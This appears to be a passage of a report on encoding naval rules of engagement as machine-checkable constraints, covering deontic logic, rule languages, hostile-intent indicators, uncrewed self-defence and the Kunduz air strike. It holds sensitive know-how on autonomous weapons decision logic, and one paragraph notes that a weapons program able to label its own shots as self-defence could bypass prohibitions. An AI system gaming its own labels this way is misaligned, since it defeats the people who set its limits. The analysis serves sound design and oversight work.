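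The MIP Information Model, from the Multilateral Interoperability Programme (a standards body of 24 countries and NATO), has since replaced JC3IEDM. The programme states that the new model includes all the operational concepts of the old one, so it should still have a way to represent ROE. It is less clear whether C2SIM, a standard for exchanging orders and reports between command systems and simulations, can represent a numbered measure.

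Even a detailed ROE record could be out of date. In the depot example, the force commander releases 321 by radio at 10:20 and confirms it in writing afterwards. A system that relied on formal messages would show the measure as dormant when the battalion was already allowed to use it. If the commander then withdrew the release by radio, the system could still show the measure as active after the battalion had lost permission. To keep the record accurate, somebody would have to enter each release and withdrawal as it happened, including those made by voice.

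## What would a profile look like as machine-readable constraints?

A constraint set is a profile written so that software can test a proposed action against it and return "permitted", "prohibited" or "refer to a human". To write one, engineers have to split each measure into values that a program can compare and state how the measures combine, which readers of a catalogue mostly have to work out by common sense. The measures encoded below, and their numbers, come from the public Sanremo Handbook by Cole and colleagues, not from NATO.

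### Permission, prohibition and obligation in symbols

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what people may and must do. According to *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright and others developed it from the 1950s, and its traditional use is the analysis of law. It adds three operators to ordinary logic. For an action *a*:

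- P *a* means that *a* is permitted.
- F *a* means that *a* is prohibited.
- O *a* means that *a* is obligatory.

Two equations link obligation (O), permission (P) and prohibition (F), with ¬ standing for "not". Prohibiting an action *a* is the same as obliging people not to do it, so F *a* = O ¬*a*. An action is permitted exactly when it is not prohibited, so P *a* = ¬F *a*.

Most Sanremo measures translate directly. Measure 23 A becomes F(warning shot) and 23 D becomes P(warning shot). The three measures that impose a requirement can apparently be written with F instead of O. Measure 31 C, for example, requires a force to identify a target by means that the drafter names. A ship that doesn't fire has no need to identify anything, so the measure becomes a ban on attacking without the identification, or F(attack ∧ ¬identified), where ∧ means "and". If engineers rewrite 31 A and 31 B in the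 same way, the constraint set needs only P and F.

The second equation is harder to apply because it makes every action either permitted or prohibited, while a profile mentions only some actions. For the rest, neither P nor F follows from the profile, so the software needs a default. Under the Sanremo default, software that cannot derive P *a* infers F *a*. Under the American default, software that cannot derive F *a* infers P *a*. The same list of measures would produce two different constraint sets, so the file has to specify its default.

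P also means less in the standard logic than in a profile. In the logic, P *a* is true if there is at least one acceptable way of doing *a*, so 23 D would mean only that some warning shot is acceptable. Officers read it as covering any warning shot that the law and the rest of the profile allow. A constraint set should therefore treat a permission as covering every action that fits its terms.

### One measure as a record

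Suppose a country at war with fictional Norland sends an uncrewed patrol vessel to guard a sea lane near neutral Vesland. Its profile includes Sanremo measure 30 A, which permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives in a named area. As a typed record, the measure might look like this:

| Field | Kind of value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Catalogue and number | Sanremo 30 A |
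| Effect | Permit or prohibit | Permit |
| Action | Entry from a fixed list | Attack |
| Actor | List of units | The patrol vessel |
| Object | Class of targets | Norland's armed forces; other military objectives |
| Place | Area on a chart | A box of 20 by 30 nautical miles around the sea lane |
| Force level | None, non-deadly or deadly | Up to deadly |
| Conditions | List of tests | The attack complies with the law of armed conflict |
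| Approving authority | A post, and whether it has released the measure | Force Commander; not released |
| Expiry | Date and time | 30 June, 18:00 |

"Typed" means that each field accepts only one kind of value. If a field takes an area on a chart, the software would reject "close to the shore", and the drafter would have to draw the area.

The sentence of 30 A supplies only the effect, the action, the object and the place. The operation order supplies the actor. Amplifications name the hostile forces and make this a retained measure. The condition comes from a note at the end of Series 30. The force level follows from the Handbook's glossary, which defines an attack as an act of violence, or an attack through computer networks, that can reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or damage. Someone has to add the expiry date, because the Sanremo message format has no field for it.

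The software still cannot determine some values. Whether a warehouse is a military objective, or an attack is lawful, depends on terms that require judgement, so the record has to mark those entries for a person to decide.

### Testing an action against the profile

The vessel's fictional profile has six measures. The table gives 31 C in its rewritten form, as a prohibition.

| Measure | Effect | Terms after the drafter has filled the slots |
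|---|---|---|
| 20 C | Permits | Force, up to and including deadly force, to accomplish the mission |
| 23 A | Prohibits | Warning shots |
| 30 A | Permits | Attack on Norland's armed forces and other military objectives inside the box (retained by the Force Commander) |
| 31 C | Prohibits | Attack on a target that thermal imaging and electronic intercepts have not both identified |
| 50 B | Prohibits | Approach closer than 2 nautical miles to Vesland's territorial sea |
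| 53 A | Prohibits | Approach closer than 500 metres to fishing vessels |

A complete Sanremo profile would also need the other compulsory measures. The software needs two unnumbered permissions, one for ordinary navigation and one for self-defence, because the Handbook leaves them outside the default.

A proposed action is a record too, with the same fields. The software compares it with each measure and gets one of three results. The measure matches if every field fits, and doesn't match if any field fails. The result is unknown if no field fails but the software can't decide at least one of them, because a sensor reading is missing or too imprecise, a judgement term is involved, or a commander hasn't released the measure. The test then works as follows:

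- The action is **prohibited** if any prohibition matches it, or if no permission matches it or might match it.
- The action is **permitted** if at least one permission matches it and every prohibition definitely does not.
- In every other case, the software **refers** the action to a human and holds it until an answer comes.

This test adapts a definition from *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025), written for a language of rules about the use of digital files. Under that definition, an event violates a policy if no permission matches it or if any prohibition does. The definition allows only two results, and a comparison with a missing value counts as a failure to match. This is safe for permissions, since an action with no matching permission is prohibited, but dangerous for prohibitions. If the patrol vessel's radar broke down, the software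 could not establish that a trawler was less than 500 metres away, so 53 A would not match and the vessel could keep closing. The "unknown" result is meant to prevent this.

The table applies the test to three situations. In the first, a trawler is not broadcasting its name, and the vessel's navigation program proposes to pass it at 700 metres so that a camera can read the name on its hull. The radar may be wrong by 40 metres either way. In the second, the name is illegible at that range, so the program proposes to pass at 530 metres. In the third, a fast boat from a Norland port enters the box. The thermal camera shows the outline of a Norland missile boat, the radio receiver picks up nothing, and the weapons program proposes an attack. "Yes" in the table means that the measure matches the action.

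| Check | Pass at 700 m | Pass at 530 m | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Navigation: yes | Navigation: yes | 20 C: yes; 30 A: unknown, not released |
| 23 A, warning shots | No | No | No |
| 31 C, identification | No | No | Yes: only one means |
| 50 B, neutral waters | No: 3.4 nautical miles away | No: 3.3 nautical miles away | No: not an approach |
| 53 A, fishing vessels | No: 660 to 740 m | Unknown: 490 to 570 m | No: not an approach |
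| **Answer** | **Permitted** | **Refer** | **Prohibited** |

In the second situation, the operator could order the vessel to pass at 560 metres, which leaves at least 520 metres after allowing for the radar error. The operator could not waive the 500-metre limit, because only higher authority can change the profile. When an action is referred to a person, that person can settle a doubtful fact or release a retained measure, but gains no authority beyond the profile.

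The distances in the table are also predictions, because the test runs before the vessel moves. Salas and colleagues distinguish monitoring, which looks for violations among past events, from access control, which checks a request in advance. They note that access control reduces to monitoring if the evaluator can predict the action's result. A trawler may turn while the vessel is on its way, so the software would have to repeat the test throughout the manoeuvre.

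Checking in advance is attractive for weapons because nobody can undo a shot. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) describes the same choice for software that controls buildings. A checker between the decision and the machinery can stop a forbidden command from running, whereas detection afterwards can only lead to a penalty. Ghoroghi adds that the checker is itself a model that makes errors and relies on sensors that drift. If the patrol vessel's radar had an error of 100 metres but the software assumed 40, the second situation would be more dangerous than it looks.

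### Where a literal encoding fails

Suppose the fast boat in the third situation switches on a radar that only Norland's navy uses. The vessel now has both identifications, so 31 C no longer matches. The software should refer the attack to the Force Commander, who has not released 30 A. Instead it returns "permitted", because the broader measure 20 C permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, which includes attacking the enemy, and the test requires only one matching permission.

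Under the Handbook's guidance on targeting, a force may attack only objectives that its ROE allow it to target, and only if a Series 20 measure permits deadly force. A literal test would also mishandle a profile that contained 30 A but nothing from Series 20. It should return "prohibited" for any proposed attack, but because 30 A might match, it would refer the attack to a human, who could then approve it.

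A dependency rule fixes this. Each kind of action gets a list of series, and the software must find a matching permission in every series on the list. For an attack, the list is Series 20 and Series 30, so a profile with nothing from Series 20 prohibits every attack. For the fast boat, 20 C now matches and 30 A is unknown, so the software refers the attack to a human. It would still do so after the commander released 30 A, because a person has to judge whether the attack is lawful.

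Warning shots raise a different problem, because the profile can both permit and forbid them. Suppose a freighter ignores radio orders to leave the sea lane, and the vessel's program proposes to fire across its bow. Permission for deadly force includes lesser force, so the software can derive P(warning shot) from 20 C. From 23 A it derives F(warning shot), which means ¬P(warning shot). The profile now contradicts itself, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including P(attack on a trawler).

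Researchers who used formal logic to allow or block a system's actions found that even simple contradictions made its behaviour hard to guarantee (Nallur, 2020, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*).

The test for the patrol vessel avoids the contradiction because any matching prohibition overrides a permission. This gives the right answer for the freighter but would give the wrong one in other profiles. Suppose a government uses 50 A to prohibit entry into Vesland's territorial sea and 50 D to permit entry there to rescue people in distress. If the prohibition always overrides the permission, 50 D has no effect and the ship may not enter to rescue them.

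A better rule gives priority to the narrower measure. One measure is narrower than another if the other matches all the same actions and at least one more. Measure 50 D is narrower than 50 A, so the ship may enter for the rescue. Measure 23 A is narrower than 20 C, so the shot across the freighter's bow stays prohibited.

Sometimes two measures overlap and neither is narrower. Measure 100 C can prohibit unguided air-to-surface weapons in a named area, while 100 E permits air-to-surface weapons against a named objective. If the objective is inside the area, both measures cover an unguided bomb dropped on it. The prohibition should probably take precedence, since the drafter seems to have wanted only guided weapons used there. But this is a design choice, because Cole and colleagues give no general rule for such conflicts and tell commanders to seek clarification when ROE are unclear. The software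 should therefore report overlaps to the drafter before the mission starts.

Traffic law has the same kind of gap. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates German rules for dual carriageways into logic. It finds that one rule gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way, another requires drivers to let others in one by one where a lane ends, and the law makes neither an exception to the other. The paper calls for a future version of the law to resolve this. An engineer who finds such a gap in a profile should likewise leave the decision to whoever granted the measures.

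The principle that a greater permission includes a lesser one should apply only to the level of force. According to a note in Series 93, compliant boardings (the crew cooperates), non-compliant boardings (nobody has agreed) and opposed boardings (the crew will resist) each need their own measure. A force with permission only for opposed boardings therefore may not board a ship whose master has invited it aboard. Software that treated permission for opposed boardings as covering compliant ones would grant a permission that nobody had approved.

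Measure 10 B, which permits non-deadly force in individual self-defence, fails for another reason. The constraint set already contains a standing permission for self-defence that covers both deadly and non-deadly force, so a literal encoding of 10 B adds nothing. A soldier may still use deadly force, which the drafter probably meant to prevent.

To fix this, 10 B should replace the standing permission, so that only N remains. The replacement rule must name the measures it applies to. Measure 10 D permits non-deadly force to protect property whose destruction would probably injure people, such as a fuel tank. If every measure in Series 10 replaced the standing permission, soldiers whose government granted only 10 D could defend the fuel tank but not themselves. Measures 10 A, 10 B and 10 C should therefore replace the permission, and 10 D and 10 E should add to it. The patrol vessel has nobody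 aboard to exercise individual self-defence, but 11 B, which covers units, has almost the same wording and needs the same treatment.

Self-defence also takes priority over most other prohibitions on force. Only measures in Series 10 to 19 can limit it, so 23 A and 31 C need a condition that they apply only outside self-defence. It is less clear whether self-defence overrides limits on position. Under the Handbook, ROE may restrict how far a force pursues an attacker, and 50 C lets the drafter make self-defence an exception to a ban on entry. This suggests that a ban without the exception still applies in self-defence, so 50 B would stop the vessel from chasing an attacker to within 2 nautical miles of Vesland's waters.

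The purpose of a shot therefore determines which measures apply to it, but no sensor can measure purpose. If the weapons program could label its own shots as self-defence, it could bypass both 23 A and 31 C. Either a person has to confirm the label, or the drafter has to define in advance, in measurable terms, when the vessel may use it.

Once a profile is in this form, software can also check it before anyone sails. Measure 102 B permits pilots to engage hostile aircraft beyond visual range, while 31 A requires visual identification of every target. A profile that contains both measures grants a permission that pilots could almost never use, and a program could find this conflict by searching for actions that pass every check. The definition of "narrower" is also useful for comparing profiles. Salas and colleagues show how to decide whether one policy is more restrictive than another, and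 a headquarters could use the same method to confirm that a subordinate commander's version of a profile permits nothing that the original grant does not.

### Existing rule languages

Engineers could use an existing notation, the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which Salas and colleagues studied. It comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. In W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. It has an action, a target, an "assigner" who issues it, an "assignee" who receives it, and constraints such as a time limit. Measure 53 A fits well, with the higher headquarters as the assigner, the vessel as the assignee, fishing vessels as the target, and a distance below 500 metres as the constraint. ODRL's usual actions include playing a song or printing a page, so a navy would have to add its own vocabulary, which W3C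 confusingly calls a "profile".

Areas and priorities are harder to express in ODRL. *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (2026) criticises existing formal accounts of the language for treating each quantity as a single number. That is enough for a distance but not for the box in 30 A, which has a length and a width. For conflicts between rules, a W3C working draft (2016) offers three settings: permissions always win, prohibitions always win, or the whole policy is invalid, which is the default. None of them lets 23 A override 20 C while 50 D overrides 50 A.

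LegalRuleML, a format for legal rules, handles priorities better. The standards organisation OASIS approved the *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) for legislation, contracts and case law. It supports permissions, prohibitions and obligations, and OASIS lists override rules, periods of validity and links to the official text among its features. Its rules can be defeasible, which *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (2017) explains as holding tentatively to a conclusion when the facts of a case support it. The permission for a warning shot that follows from 20 C could therefore stand until 23 A overrode it. The format also records the authority behind a rule, so a reader could trace each entry to the body that granted it.

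Linear temporal logic describes how events may follow one another. Esterle and colleagues used it for traffic rules, writing each rule in the form □(premise ⇒ conclusion), where □ means "always" and ⇒ means "implies", and putting exceptions into the premise. In this notation, 53 A becomes □(fishing vessel ⇒ distance ≥ 500 m).

The logic is most useful where the order of events matters. Measure 57 E permits force against units that have entered an area and failed to leave when warned. The formula ¬fire U warned, where U means "until", requires the vessel to hold its fire until it has given a warning. Read strictly, it also requires the vessel to give a warning at some point, even if the intruder leaves first, so a small difference in operator can change what a measure requires.

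Temporal logic has no operator for permission. A captain who is allowed to fire but never does leaves the same record of events as one who is forbidden to fire, so a formula about those events can't distinguish them. Engineers have to write each permission as an exception to a ban, which no longer shows who granted it. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) combines deontic operators with time and applies them to some of Intel's proposed safety rules for self-driving cars. Such a logic could express both 57 E and the permission behind it.

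| What a profile needs | LegalRuleML | ODRL | Linear temporal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions and prohibitions | Both | Both | Prohibitions only |
| Priority between measures | Set rule by rule | One setting for the whole policy | Exceptions written in by hand |
| Order of events | Some support for time in rules | Duties to perform before using a permission | Expressed directly |
| Who granted the measure | Recorded with the source | Named as assigner | Not recorded |

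*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) instead proposes converting each rule into a degree of compliance, on the grounds that deontic systems return only permitted, forbidden or obligatory. This could help with steering. A vessel 510 metres from a trawler and one 900 metres away both comply with 53 A, but the first should already be turning. A degree of compliance makes little sense for 23 A, since a ship either fires a warning shot or does not.

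LegalRuleML looks like the best of these formats for storing and exchanging a profile, with a separate program to run the test and return the "refer" answer. But two programs could still get different results from the same file, because OASIS designed LegalRuleML to be neutral between systems of logic, so the file does not specify how a program should reason from it. ODRL has a similar weakness. Salas and colleagues report that its formal semantics was still a draft in August 2025, and that each system has evaluated policies in its own way. Two navies could load the same file containing 10 B, and one navy's software could allow deadly force in self-defence while the other's refused it. To prevent this, the navies would have to exchange the priority and dependency rules along with the measures, and run both programs on the same test situations before relying on either.

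## Which measures could a machine apply, and which need human judgement?

A machine can apply a measure if each of its terms reduces to a quantity that the machine can sense or be given beforehand. A vessel with a working radar can apply "closer than 500 metres" but not "to accomplish the mission", because no instrument measures what a mission needs. The measures sorted below, and their numbers, come from the public Sanremo Handbook, not from NATO.

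In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) of the US Military Academy describes a similar scale for rules in general. Computer commands are at one end, and are so concrete that anyone who understands one knows how to apply it. Moral rules, such as treating people with respect, are at the other end. They govern countless situations and leave people to work out what to do in each. Schieman places most laws between the two. The Sanremo measures cover much of this scale, but they are worded so uniformly that readers can't tell from the wording how hard each one is to apply.

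### Ten series sorted

The table sorts ten series, which contain 46 of the Handbook's 292 measures. These series cover where a force may go, how it must identify a target and when it may use force. They are not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the catalogue.

| Series | Subject | Class | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Borders and areas | Mostly measurable | Position relative to a line on a chart |
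| 52 | Air reconnaissance | Mostly measurable | Position and altitude |
| 53 | Distance from others | Mostly measurable | Range to a contact |
| 31 | Identification of targets | Measurable with error | Whether enough sensors or sources agree |
| 102 | Air-to-air engagements | Measurable with error | Whether the target is beyond visual range |
| 10 | Individual self-defence | Judgement | Whether an attack is imminent |
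| 11 | Unit self-defence | Judgement | Whether an attack is imminent |
| 12 | Protection of others | Judgement | Whether someone faces an attack or a serious crime |
| 20 | Force for the mission | Judgement | What the mission requires |
| 30 | Attack | Judgement | Who and what is a lawful target |

By this count, 15 measures are mostly measurable, eight are measurable with error and 23 depend on judgement.

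Series 50 is mostly measurable, because a satellite receiver supplies the vessel's position and the drafter supplies the boundary. If two countries dispute the boundary, the drafter has to choose a line, because the software can't settle the dispute. Measures 50 C and 50 D also depend on why the vessel is entering an area. A person can supply that purpose, for example by assigning the vessel to a rescue.

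Measure 52 C sets a minimum altitude above ground level. A drone that measures its height above the sea therefore also needs a map of the terrain, or it could break the limit by flying level towards a hill. "Reconnaissance" is less clear, since a drone that navigates by camera films everything beneath it. A drafter could settle this by treating any flight with the camera on as reconnaissance.

Series 53 needs a range and a category, such as "fishing vessels". Software will sometimes misclassify a boat, but it can treat every unidentified boat as a fishing vessel and accept a few detours. Target identification has no similarly safe default, because treating every doubtful boat as civilian may let a missile boat through, while treating it as hostile may kill a fishing crew.

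A program can count how many means of identification agree, as 31 C requires, but each can be wrong. Suppose a thermal camera mistakes one civilian boat in 20 for a missile boat, and a radio receiver wrongly attributes a naval radar to one in 50. If the errors are independent, both sensors will be wrong about one civilian boat in 1,000. In a sea lane used by 2,000 civilian boats a month, they will misidentify two as missile boats. If two real missile boats pass through in the same month and both sensors identify them, half of the missile boat identifications will be wrong.

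These rates are invented, and the real result could be worse because errors often occur together. A former missile boat that now works as a fisheries inspection vessel may still have its original hull and radar. Both sensors would then misidentify it, and their results would count as two agreeing means under the measure.

Measure 31 A requires visual identification. A note extends "visual" to binoculars, telescopes and periscopes, but 31 B lists electro-optical means separately, so a video camera seems not to count as visual. If so, a crewless vessel could never satisfy 31 A. A government that wants such a vessel to be able to fire should use 31 C and name the sensors.

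Series 102 refers to visual range, which changes with haze, light and the size of the other aircraft. A drafter could replace visual range with a fixed distance, but somebody would still have to apply the word "hostile" in 102 B.

The four measures in Series 20 need human judgement. None has a SPECIFY slot where the drafter could put a number. Sinking a patrol boat during an embargo might stop the smuggling or start a war, and whether it would help to accomplish the mission depends on what the government wants from the embargo.

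In Series 30, the phrase "taking a direct part in hostilities" is especially hard to apply. A civilian who fires a rocket is taking a direct part and one who sells bread to the rocket crew is not, but lawyers disagree about a driver who brings rockets from a distant depot. On a thermal camera, a van carrying bread and a truck carrying rockets may look the same. Measure 30 C is easier to apply because it prohibits attack on named property. A drafter can give the coordinates of a dam, and the software can refuse any attack on it.

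How hard it is to judge whether an attack is "imminent" depends on the threat. A missile six kilometres away and closing at 300 metres a second will arrive in 20 seconds, and its purpose is clear. A motorboat at the same distance, closing at 20 metres a second, will arrive in five minutes and may turn away at any point. Dividing distance by speed gives a time to impact for both, but that figure comes close to settling whether an attack is imminent only in the missile's case. This helps to explain why navies already use automatic guns such as Phalanx against missiles.

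### The targeting checklist

Cole and colleagues' handbook includes a model targeting checklist of 11 steps. Most steps have a yes-or-no answer that leads to another step or to the words "DO NOT ATTACK", so the checklist looks easy to program. In the table, a "lookup" needs only a stored record, an "estimate" is a prediction or measurement that may be wrong, and a "value judgement" requires someone to decide how much something matters or how much effort is enough.

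| Step | Matter to settle | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authority under ROE or orders | Lookup, once somebody has classified the target |
| 2 | Presence on a no-strike or restricted list | Lookup |
| 3 | Effective contribution to enemy military action | Value judgement |
| 4 | Definite military advantage from the attack | Value judgement |
| 5 | Expected harm to civilians or civilian objects | Estimate |
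| 6 | Permission for such harm in the directive and ROE | Lookup |
| 7 | Another target with the same advantage and less risk | Estimate, but "same advantage" needs judgement |
| 8 | All feasible precautions taken | Value judgement |
| 9 | Effective warning given, where circumstances permit | Estimate |
| 10 | Civilian harm excessive in relation to the advantage | Value judgement |
| 11 | Attack permitted, with a duty to keep monitoring | Estimate, repeated until the attack ends |

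Steps 3 and 4 cover whether the target is a military objective. A bridge may carry ammunition one week and only refugees the next, so a stored answer may become wrong. Step 10 requires comparing things with no common unit, such as two dead farmers and a day's delay to an enemy column. A program could compare them only if someone had first given each a value.

Step 8 has no obvious stopping point. If a precaution is missing, the planner must take it and then reassess the step. A drone can nearly always circle once more, and whether another circuit is "feasible" depends on the fuel, the danger and the possible consequences of delay.

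A commander can turn part of step 10 into an estimate. According to Cole and colleagues, higher authority may prohibit attacks that are expected to cause any collateral damage, or to kill or injure more than a stated number of people. Software could check a casualty forecast against such a limit. A person would still have to make the legal comparison between civilian harm and military advantage for every attack within the limit, since one civilian death can be excessive if the advantage is trivial.

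Step 5 may be the weakest point. If the planner expects no harm to civilians, the checklist goes straight to step 11 and skips everything about precautions, warnings and excessive harm. A single wrong estimate therefore removes most of the protection for civilians. No step establishes how the planner knows what is at the target, although Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify it. A software version should add that check before step 3.

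Whether people must make these judgements is disputed. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to perform it, and that autonomous systems may one day perform it as well as people or better. The Red Cross takes the opposite view. Even if Jensen is right about the law, someone would have to show that a system could do the analysis, and steps 4 and 10 have no agreed answers to test it against.

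### Hostile intent

Hostile intent seems the most promising judgement term to automate, because the Handbook breaks it into observable signs. Under its guidance, an opponent must have both the capability to attack and the intention. A force may then act on a reasonable belief, based on all the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent. Cole and colleagues give seven examples of conduct that may show hostile intent:

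- aiming or directing weapons;
- adopting an attack profile;
- closing within weapon release range;
- illuminating with radar or laser designators;
- passing targeting information;
- laying naval mines, or preparing to;
- failing to respond to queries, warnings and similar measures.

A vessel's sensors could detect several of these indicators. But the Handbook adds that no checklist of them is conclusive, and tells forces to use their best judgement along with intelligence and political and military factors.

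Suppose an engineer ignores this, gives each indicator one point and sets the threshold for hostile intent at three. A foreign coastguard cutter on a routine patrol comes within gun range with its gun pointing forward. Its navigation radar sweeps the vessel, and its radio operator is listening to another channel. The cutter scores four points, enough to count as hostile intent. A dinghy full of explosives that drifts in among some fishing boats, while its crew wave and answer the radio politely, scores nothing until it is alongside.

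Different weights might fix these two cases but would fail in others, because what each sign means depends on the situation. If the cutter's government had declared war that morning, the same approach would mean something very different.

Any threshold also trades one kind of error for another. In his 1993 primer *Rules of Engagement*, the Canadian naval officer Guy Phillips wants commanders to find the middle ground between the errors of two American warships. In 1987 the USS *Stark* failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 of the crew. A year later the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A lower threshold for firing might have saved the *Stark*'s sailors, but would make mistakes like the *Vincennes*'s more likely.

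When time allows, a force can try to clarify an opponent's intentions. The Handbook suggests radio queries, visual and noise signals, physical barriers, a change of course to see whether the other vessel follows, and warning shots. A machine could do many of these if its profile allowed them, and it would not get tired or frightened while waiting for a reply.

Another suggestion is to illuminate the other vessel with fire control radar, which guides weapons, but this is also listed as a sign of hostile intent. If two automated vessels met, each might switch on its radar to test the other and treat the other's radar as a threat. Human crews can make the same mistake, but they may act slowly enough for someone to make radio contact first. Designers should probably require a person's approval before a machine uses any test that an opponent could mistake for an attack.

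### Self-defence without a crew

The Handbook defines individual self-defence as the right of an individual to defend "himself or herself". An uncrewed vessel has no such individual aboard. Unit self-defence, the right of a unit's commander to defend the unit and other units of the same nation, may still cover it. The commander could be ashore, and the vessel could be a unit or part of one. An American definition quoted by Phillips extends unit self-defence to "an element" of a unit, which would make it easier to include a vessel that is only part of one.

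The vessel may instead be only property. The Handbook's general definition of self-defence includes property, but Measures 10 D, 10 E and 11 E to 11 G treat the defence of property as self-defence only when its loss would probably injure people or threaten their lives. Otherwise, a force needs a measure from Series 40 or 41, such as 40 C, which permits deadly force to protect property belonging to the force.

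Whether a crewless vessel counts as a unit or as property matters because self-defence needs no authorisation, while the use of force to protect property must be authorised under Series 40. Suppose a gunboat fires on a crewless patrol vessel far from any other ship. Under a profile that does not mention property, the vessel may return fire if it is a unit but not if it is property. The distinction matters less if the vessel is shielding a troopship from the gunboat, because its loss would put people in danger.

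The property reading is safer where nobody's life depends on the vessel. The right of self-defence allows a sailor to act on a reasonable belief because the sailor could die waiting for certainty. When a crewless vessel waits, the risk is to its owner's money, so a government can order it to query the gunboat again, retreat or even take the first hit. Countries that reject deadly force in defence of property might have to accept the loss of such vessels.

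On the other hand, a vessel that never defends itself invites attack, and it may carry missiles or codes that an enemy would like to have. Intruders could also climb aboard without attacking anyone. Series 22 covers this case, with 22 B permitting non-deadly force to prevent the unauthorised boarding of named ships and 22 C permitting deadly force. Drafters should therefore state whether a crewless vessel is a unit or property, so that the standing permission for self-defence in a constraint set does not cover it by accident. They should grant whatever protection they want it to have through measures from Series 22 and 40.

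### The Kunduz air strike

Even a measure with clear terms can permit the wrong attack if it is applied to false information. On 4 September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein, the German commander of a base at Kunduz in Afghanistan, ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers. His troops belonged to ISAF, the NATO-led force, so NATO's ROE applied rather than the Sanremo measures. NATO's ROE profile for ISAF is classified, but the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes what happened that night.

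Insurgents had hijacked the tankers the day before and killed one of the drivers. The tankers then got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from the base, and the insurgents had people from nearby villages siphon off the fuel.

An aircraft found the tankers at about 00:15, and its video showed vehicles and many people. An informant told the command post through an interpreter that the people were armed insurgents and that no civilians were there. His description matched the video. When the aircraft ran low on fuel and left, a sergeant at the command post asked for another, and headquarters replied that air support was available only if ISAF troops were in contact with the enemy. At about 01:00 Klein declared "troops in contact", and two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later.

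The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused. The informant again confirmed that only insurgents were on the sandbank. At 01:49 the jets dropped two 500-pound bombs. The dead included Abdul Hanan's sons, aged twelve and eight.

| Condition | What the command post reported or believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Troops in contact with the enemy | Declared at about 01:00 | No ISAF troops were in contact |
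| Civilians at the target | None, according to the informant | Villagers, including children, were there |
| Threat from the tankers | Acute, according to Klein | The tankers were stuck and people were emptying them |

The last row is the most debatable. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2010) records Klein telling a German parliamentary inquiry about warnings that insurgents would use stolen vehicles as bombs. On 25 August an attack with a tanker in Kandahar had killed 39 people, and on 3 September an ambush had wounded three of his own troops. The Local's *Klein tells inquiry he ordered Kunduz air strike in a rush* (2010) reports that he also feared losing the jets to another mission and had too few ground troops to send. But a tanker stuck on a sandbank was not about to drive into a German base, so the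 danger was probably not imminent in the ordinary sense.

The pilots may also have received false answers. World Socialist Web Site (2009), a partisan outlet that draws on the magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that they asked twice about enemy contact and the need for a low pass, and that the Germans claimed contact and an immediate threat both times. It also cites *Der Spiegel*'s view that Klein could not have ordered the strike on his own authority without both conditions. That would make the two claims decisive under the ROE, but their profile is not public and the account is second-hand.

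Nobody has established how many people died. Germany paid 5,000 dollars for each of 91 people killed and 11 injured. Estimates of civilian deaths range from 14 to 113, according to Verfassungsblog (2021), a law blog. The highest figure matches a survey cited by the German party Die Linke. The survey's author told the inquiry that most of the victims were poor villagers collecting fuel for their families.

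The German federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010, accepting that Klein believed only insurgents were present. It was almost two in the morning during Ramadan, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and the area was an insurgent stronghold. The Court later found that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately, but it did not examine whether the strike was lawful. A document from the Bundestag (2011) inquiry contains the view that, given what Klein knew about the sandbank, the strike was not militarily appropriate.

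Klein had faced a similar decision in April, hours after taking command, when his troops were under fire and he asked for air support. The aircraft made low passes and dropped flares, but did not use live weapons, because nobody had clearly identified the enemy and there was a risk of hitting civilians. In September, when no troops were under fire at the sandbank, he rejected the low pass and chose bombs. He told the inquiry that a commander never has a complete picture and has to decide at some point. A prosecutor was considering his case at the time, so he had reasons to stress the pressure he was under.

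### What software would have done at Kunduz

The command post could have used a program that allowed a strike only if troops were in contact and no civilians were expected at the target. That program would have permitted the strike if the staff had entered the two answers that Klein accepted. The Sanremo checklist would have done little better, because answering "no" at step 5 leads straight to the attack.

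A better program could have tested one of the answers, "troops in contact". If it tracked the positions of friendly units, it could have checked for one near the sandbank. It would probably have found none, and the condition would then have failed, whatever Klein had declared. People at Kunduz treated this measurable condition as a formality, perhaps because declaring it was the only way to get the jets. Any rule that controls access to something people badly want gives them a reason to enter whatever answer satisfies it, even a false one, so designers should take such facts from sensors wherever they can.

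The program could not have tested the informant's claim about civilians in the same way. In aerial video taken at night, a farmer with a fuel can looks much like an insurgent with one. The informant's account matched what the camera did show, such as the tankers and the people around them, and this made him seem reliable about whether those people were civilians, which the camera couldn't show. A program that counted the informant and the video as two agreeing sources would have made the same mistake.

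### Using the measurable part as a limit

One reply to these difficulties is that a machine does not need to apply a whole profile. It can enforce the measures with measurable conditions as limits and refer everything else to a person. It would not enter forbidden waters, attack the dam named in 30 C or fire after one identification when the profile requires two. Passing these checks would not authorise an attack.

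This works well for movement, where software can permit some actions without asking anyone. Attacks need permissions from Series 20 and Series 30, which both depend on human judgement, so the software could prohibit an attack or refer it to a person, but never permit one.

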